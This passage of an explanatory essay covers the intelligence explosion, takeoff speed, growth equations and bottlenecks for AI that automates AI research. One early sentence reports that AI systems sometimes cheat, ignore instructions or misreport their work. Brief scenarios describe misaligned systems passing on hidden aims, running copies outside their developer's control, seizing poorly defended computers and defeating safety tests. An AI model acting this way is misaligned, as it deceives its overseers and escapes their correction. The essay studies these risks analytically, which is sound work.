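# Whether AI could progress so fast that mistakes become irreversible, and what a "critical moment" means for timelines

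## How fast AI could improve and whether errors could be undone

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical concern because AI companies now use their systems to do much of the work of building the next ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

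One worry is that AI could improve so quickly that people make a mistake they can never undo. This combines two claims, one about speed and one about reversibility. Either can be true without the other, which gives four possible combinations, though people often treat the two claims as one.

Suppose AI improves slowly and errors stay correctable. A company releases a model that gives dangerous medical advice, doctors notice, and a regulator spends a year writing a rule. By then the models on sale are only a little stronger than the harmful one, so the rule still fits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes such a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company would release successively stronger systems and learn from each, to avoid situations where there is only "one shot to get it right".

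Errors might still be correctable even if AI progresses fast. For example, AI could gain several years' worth of hacking skill in a month, and criminals could use it to break into half the world's companies. If defenders had the same skill, they could find and patch the holes at the same pace, then restore the lost files from backups. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep up with each other like this in largely digital domains.

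Mistakes could become irreversible even if AI progresses slowly. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines weak, narrow AI systems spreading through the economy while their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. So many people make money from these systems that nobody can muster the political support to slow down. Plenty of time passes without any dramatic event, but people can no longer change course by the time they want to.

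The scenarios that cause most alarm combine fast AI progress with errors that can't be corrected. In one, an AI company hands its research over to misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Over one summer, those systems train successors with the same hidden aims, and copies start running on computers outside the company's control before anyone understands the first odd result.

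Speed and reversibility are logically independent, but in practice speed matters a great deal for reversibility, because correction takes time and some corrections take much longer than others. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person after another. Faster progress in biology therefore helps the threat more than the remedy.

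In discussions of irreversible error, the point of no return is the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to take control over everyone else. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and the first critical try is the first time people could not survive a failure of alignment and learn from it.

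The point of no return can come well before anything visible happens. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rival groups will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might be years away, but it is already too late to prevent it.

"First critical try" sounds more damning than it is. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, since you would not get to learn from a deadly poison. Nobody loses sleep over it, because poison is so unlikely. People also do sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough from safer tests that resembled the real thing. What matters for AI, then, is whether experiments on weaker systems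 teach enough about the strong one. They might not, particularly if the systems are working to defeat the tests. Carlsmith adds two complications: people may not know when the critical try is happening, and there may never be one of the standard kind, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough that no single AI could take over. (Groups of AIs are a harder case.)

### The inputs to AI progress

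Whether any of this could happen quickly depends on what makes AI better. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its outputs match examples or earn rewards. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat a model's capabilities as the product of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the data it learns from, and algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a developer gets out of each unit of compute.

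Better algorithms can substitute for more chips. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and its algorithms become ten times as efficient, the result is roughly what a hundred times the compute would have produced with the old methods. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. That efficiency has grown fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. The estimate covers only skill at predicting text, and they caution that a fuller measure would include other abilities and how the gains depend on scale.

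Researchers improve algorithms by having ideas, writing code and running experiments, and the experiments need compute beyond what the big training runs use. Researchers also increasingly use AI systems to do some of this work, which takes more compute still. This creates a feedback loop, because a better model can do more of the research that produces better algorithms, and those algorithms produce a better model.

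How fast the loop turns depends on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three cases:

- Software, which covers training algorithms, improvements made to a model after its main training, artificially generated data, and everything else that isn't compute.
- Chip technology, the design and research work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that TSMC uses.
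- Chip production, meaning the building of more chips, and of the factories to make them in.

Software has by far the shortest delays. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. A new full-scale training run can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, but developers can keep improving an existing model without starting again. Small software gains could therefore feed back into research within weeks. Chip factories and data centres can't improve that quickly, because manufacturing and construction take years however good the design is.

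People understand the slow loop better. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that once a chip can do a knowledge worker's job, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. That money pays for more chips, which both train and run more AI. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the algorithmic loop, on which the fear of a sudden explosion mainly rests.

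As of December 2026, AI already does much of the work in that software loop. According to Chan and colleagues, it writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, and the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. AI systems have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem, and an automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But AI systems also sometimes cheat, ignore instructions or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. AI seems weakest at open-ended research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers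 graded the results. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they were bad at recognising that an approach had failed and starting over. The experiment predates GPT-6, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

### From Good's machine to the takeoff debate

In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing described how intelligent machines might learn and improve their own capabilities (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.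 Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The paper's abstract opens by tying human survival to the early construction of such a machine, so Good was not simply sounding an alarm. Good did attach the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave this out when they repeat the argument, but Gizmodo includes it.

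Good's argument is weakest in its claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some other input may run short, so progress can fade even with machines doing all the research. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist, but the loop's strength has to be measured.

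Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps inventing it. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky used it for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, which he compared to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to explode, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. A sudden increase in hardware might also contribute to an explosion, for instance if a slowly improving AI gained thousands of times more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet.

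One reader replied under the post that fast versus slow was a false dichotomy, because the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value and there is no natural dividing line until somebody estimates it. The objection is fair, since Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, which makes it hard to be confident that intermediate rates are very unlikely.

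Some authors now apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would include most of the history of toolmaking, while others reserve it for AI research done without human involvement. In its strict sense, "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The looser sense, years of progress in months, is more useful here because institutions could be overwhelmed long before capabilities became infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the narrower condition that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. By their rough calculation, the feedback is not yet strong enough to meet this condition, though it is getting stronger.

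Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008 was the economist Robin Hanson. They debated on the blog Overcoming Bias late that year and on stage in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" was slang for a sudden explosion.) According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on the last. The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it became known as takeoff, "hard" if sudden and "soft" if gradual. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* counts years or decades as soft, and suggests that slow hardware or the need to wait for real-world feedback might hold an AI to that pace. Yudkowsky later had a similar debate with the researcher Paul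 Christiano, who also expected a gradual takeoff but thought weaker AI would transform the world before that happened.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff speed is a separate matter, and a forecaster can be fairly sure of one while having little idea about the other.

In one hypothetical case, takeoff starts in January 2031 and lasts three months. In another, it starts in January 2028 and lasts six years. If people can change course until takeoff ends, then as of December 2026 the early start leaves them about seven years in total and the late start a little over four, even though the late start allows three more years before takeoff. The gap is much bigger for work that requires having the powerful systems, such as finding out how they fail. The early start leaves six years for that work, and the late start leaves three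 months. Moving the late start back to 2040 would give it the larger total, but there would still be only three months to work with the powerful systems.

A passage from an OpenAI essay, reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, divides possible futures by short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and reports that many at the company think short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest. However, a slow takeoff that started later would give the same time during takeoff and more time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges this, and explains that the only reason to start early is that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow.

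Part of the reasoning is about a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that builds up before anyone knows how to make full use of it. The later the decisive algorithms arrive, the more hardware they can spread across at once. Betting on an early takeoff to limit the overhang may have been reasonable when OpenAI did it. The bet looks weaker now because even an early takeoff would happen with many chips available. By the figure that Chan and colleagues cite, AI companies are spending a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

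## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

The chips that train an AI model can afterwards run many copies of it. Once a model can do a researcher's job, a company can have as many AI researchers as its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI has the computing power to generate in a day, about ten trillion, by the number a researcher's day of work would take, about 500,000. The second number is the average that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. It could be ten times higher or lower, so the full range is 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers today.

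This calculation assumes that every chip is used for research, with none left for customers, and that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. The second assumption could be badly wrong at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that early automated researchers need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, roughly as many as the leading companies already have.

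Even a small AI workforce could grow quickly, though. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the ability. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. But if software improvements alone sustained those rates, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after between eight months and a little over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

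### Why the loop might speed up or fade

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and can't gain from doing it again.

Forethought illustrates the problem with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the system's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though more systems are working on it.

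Now suppose that the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly, so that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two systems finish the three papers in a month and a half, and four systems finish the next four and a half in just over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and after eight months the toy model has an infinite number of AI systems.

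In both versions, research gets harder and the workforce doubles every time efficiency does. Efficiency doubles faster each time if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slower if it needs more. If it needs exactly twice as much, the extra workers cancel out the extra difficulty and every doubling takes two months.

### The growth equation

Most analyses of the loop use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

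dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves over time. E is the effective amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The other two symbols are constants that researchers have to estimate from data:

- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
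- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every month. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

With human researchers, E grows only when companies hire. Under full automation, E depends on the software itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting that into the equation gives:

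dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per month:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. This ratio is also the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

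The step from E to kA is simple if A measures how efficiently a model runs, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. It's much less simple if A measures training efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level. More efficient training lets the developer build a smarter AI, and the equation then holds only if the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable, and it affects everything that follows because the existing estimates of r for AI mostly come from training efficiency.

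### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Adding up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, gives:

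4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result is very sensitive to λ, as the same sum shows for lower values:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | about 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 100% | about 40 months |
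| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 116% | about 78 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every row. When r is 1, progress continues at today's percentage rate throughout. When λ is 0.8, progress slows to about a quarter of its original rate by the end, even though AI is doing all the research and the workforce has grown 512-fold.

The acceleration in the top row can't continue for long. Because each doubling is 24% shorter than the last, an infinite number of them fit into about 19 months. The tenth doubling would take 12 days and the thirtieth less than an hour and a half, which is not enough time to train a new model or even test one properly. So the equation must stop being accurate before month 19. Chan and colleagues accept this, and note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The example is only useful for the early part of the acceleration,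 and nobody knows how long that part would last.

The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill (2025), who report the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call such values unrealistic themselves. They think the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

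The 17-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the highest value that the standard theory allows, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. So even if r were known exactly, the time required would still be uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The whole schedule also scales with the length of the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include threefold and tenfold a year. Nine doublings would take about 29 months if the starting rate were threefold a year, and about 14 months if it were tenfold.

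### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill, working for the research institute Epoch AI, used the number of papers published each year in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns from rewards) as a proxy for research effort. They measured progress by the fall in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

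The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades in those fields.

Forethought relied on earlier estimates from Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates come from much the same method and share many of its faults, so they provide less independent support for an r above 1 than they appear to.

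Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. The true r is higher than the estimate if the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster. The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

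The most worrying bias comes from growth in computing power. Developers used far more compute each year over the period studied, and some ideas only help much at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones without it. Anyone estimating r from these data may credit such gains entirely to researchers, although they also depended on bigger computers. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay roughly fixed, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

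Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that counts compute as an input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. They add that if AI labour grows while the compute for experiments doesn't, all their estimates should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

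Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in ability may help research far more than the equation implies.

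Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same complaint about the standard equation. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

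An explosion requires AI to become both cheaper and more capable. If AI gets cheaper without getting more capable, companies end up with a huge number of AI workers waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks. If it gets more capable without getting cheaper, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. An explosion can happen in this model without full automation, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

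To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months, which gives an estimate of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for the returns on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs from their plausible ranges.

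That is close to even odds, but I would be wary of treating it as a forecast because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing that measuring efficiency progress would help most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data from AI companies could resolve much of the disagreement.

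### How long each round takes

The standard growth equation treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test each improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the equation suggests.

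Ord compares the loop to the squeal of a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well, but the steps in AI research can last months.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so AI's capabilities can't become infinite by that date, however quickly the gains grow. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires the rounds to shrink fast enough that their total length stays finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the total never exceeds four years.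 Rounds that last a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, which is less than the three months of a full-scale training run. If improvements feed back into research only once every three months and everything else stays the same, the software passes the 512-fold mark after 30 months instead of 17, and it never reaches infinity. Progress still accelerates, from a 40% improvement in the first three-month round to a fivefold improvement in the tenth.

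Three months is probably too long for the whole loop, because some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the tools and instructions around a fixed model. But Ord expects such quick loops to run out of gains soon unless the model itself also changes. On this view, the most likely path is that growth first speeds up, while AI takes over from people and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle at a steady but very high percentage rate. Progress then levels off when AI approaches some limit.

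An explosion is hard to recognise while it is happening. AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever without reaching infinity, though observers would naturally conclude that it was heading there. An r above 1 over a short period is some evidence of an explosion, but r could change later. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

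Ord also doubts that time horizons are a good measure of the loop. A model that did every task of the kind on METR's test with perfect reliability would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. That is a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate, which depends on time horizons. The efficiency estimate, which is closer to the threshold, doesn't have this weakness.

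### How large and how fast an explosion could be

The 17-month example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first start work. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the rest of the example stayed the same, nine doublings would take less than four months, compared with more than three years at today's pace.

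The jump matters even if progress slows afterwards. With a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. Forethought estimates that this is roughly what the best AI systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The difference is that these systems would already be able to do all of AI research. With an r of 3, the later doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and some limit would have to stop the process within three months.

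Nobody knows where that limit is. Forethought thinks physical limits could be far above the abilities of the first fully automated AI researchers. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might hit first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of what is physically possible and still leave human researchers far behind.

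Progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't keep accelerating. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. This would not be an explosion under the growth equation, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. If a regulator took a year to write a rule, the systems it was written for would be ten years out of date by that measure.

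## What could slow the acceleration or stop it

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to AI research. But an AI company that suddenly had ten million automated researchers would still have to run its experiments on the chips it already owned. It might also run short of data, wait months for training runs to finish, or still need people for some jobs.

### Compute for experiments

One of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion is that researchers might not have enough chips to test their ideas, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

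How much the shortage matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. A restaurant can replace waiters with ordering screens, but extra cooks are no use once every stove is taken. In AI research, labour can replace compute if researchers with more time design better experiments or discard bad ideas before testing them, but not if every promising idea eventually needs a large training run.

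The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), puts a number on this. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important to a company, and its research workforce then grows 100-fold while its chips stay the same:

| σ | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
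| 0 | no change |

When σ is 0.5, even an infinite workforce would only double the company's research effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as usual. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

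One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes, and the method puts σ at 2.58.

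Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each one needs more compute as those runs grow. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even though chips became cheaper. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

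The same companies' behaviour is consistent with an explosion or with almost no benefit from extra AI labour, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. But this is a one-time gain, and AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to stop the bottleneck from returning.

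Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2024, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

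Compute for training runs might also be a bottleneck, because some of the best ideas help much more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have improved training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. But researchers may have found so many large-scale ideas because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

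### Training data

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are at the task.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same method could work for much of AI research, since an AI can change code, run it and see whether training gets faster. It is harder to apply in biology, where feedback may come from slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

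The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks automated researchers could also produce better data. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did. Public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better artificially generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could replace them could presumably do it too.

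This is a good reply to the claim that progress needs an endless supply of human experts, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, because AI systems could help design new practice problems for their successors.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify. Humans would then do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they ship software only moderately faster.

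The tasks still left to people could limit the acceleration. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as ever over the other 10%, the project takes a tenth of the time it used to, however many AI workers are added.

The limit is higher if people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and if plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a lack of another. In Tadepalli's model, the most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort is:

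(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Both limits rise steeply as AI automates the last tasks, which is why Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion without full automation. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research that can also produce one. But if AI permanently stalls at 90% of tasks, research effort eventually stops growing. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back the rest.

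Narayanan's precedent is useful evidence about the next few years, when people will probably still choose the research questions and judge the results. It's weaker evidence about systems that can also do those jobs. Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome its current limits in creativity and judgement, but would still like people to keep a role in the research because it helps them stay in control.

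### Long training runs and crowded research

A larger workforce doesn't make the chips in a three-month training run calculate faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could improve existing models between runs and use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training.

However, shorter training runs leave less compute for improving the model. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could use the same chips to reproduce its current model in nine days instead of three months, or spend the full three months training a much better one. If each generation has to be a large improvement on the last, developers will often choose the longer run. Nobody has direct evidence on how much this would slow the loop. As Ord showed, a minimum length for each round rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, but it still allows very large gains in each round.

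Duplicated work could also slow progress, and it is one reason λ may be below 1. Copies of one AI model may be especially likely to repeat each other's work because they share the same training. Salvaggio argues that AI agents working together tend to converge on the same ideas, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that repetition will get worse as companies add more agents and compute. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large groups of agents can produce dramatic gains.

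Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of how much extra spending on AI agents achieves. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

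One explanation for the result is that a large group of agents quickly solves the easy problems, and adding more agents of the same ability doesn't help with the hard ones. More capable agents could solve those, though, so this is mainly an argument against relying on numbers alone. Speed also avoids some duplicated work, because one researcher working ten times as fast doesn't repeat what anyone else is doing. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, estimates that AI systems already work at about that speed.

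### Is the loop strong enough?

Measuring the strength of the whole loop may be easier than measuring each friction separately. Cunningham and colleagues do this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if:

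return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

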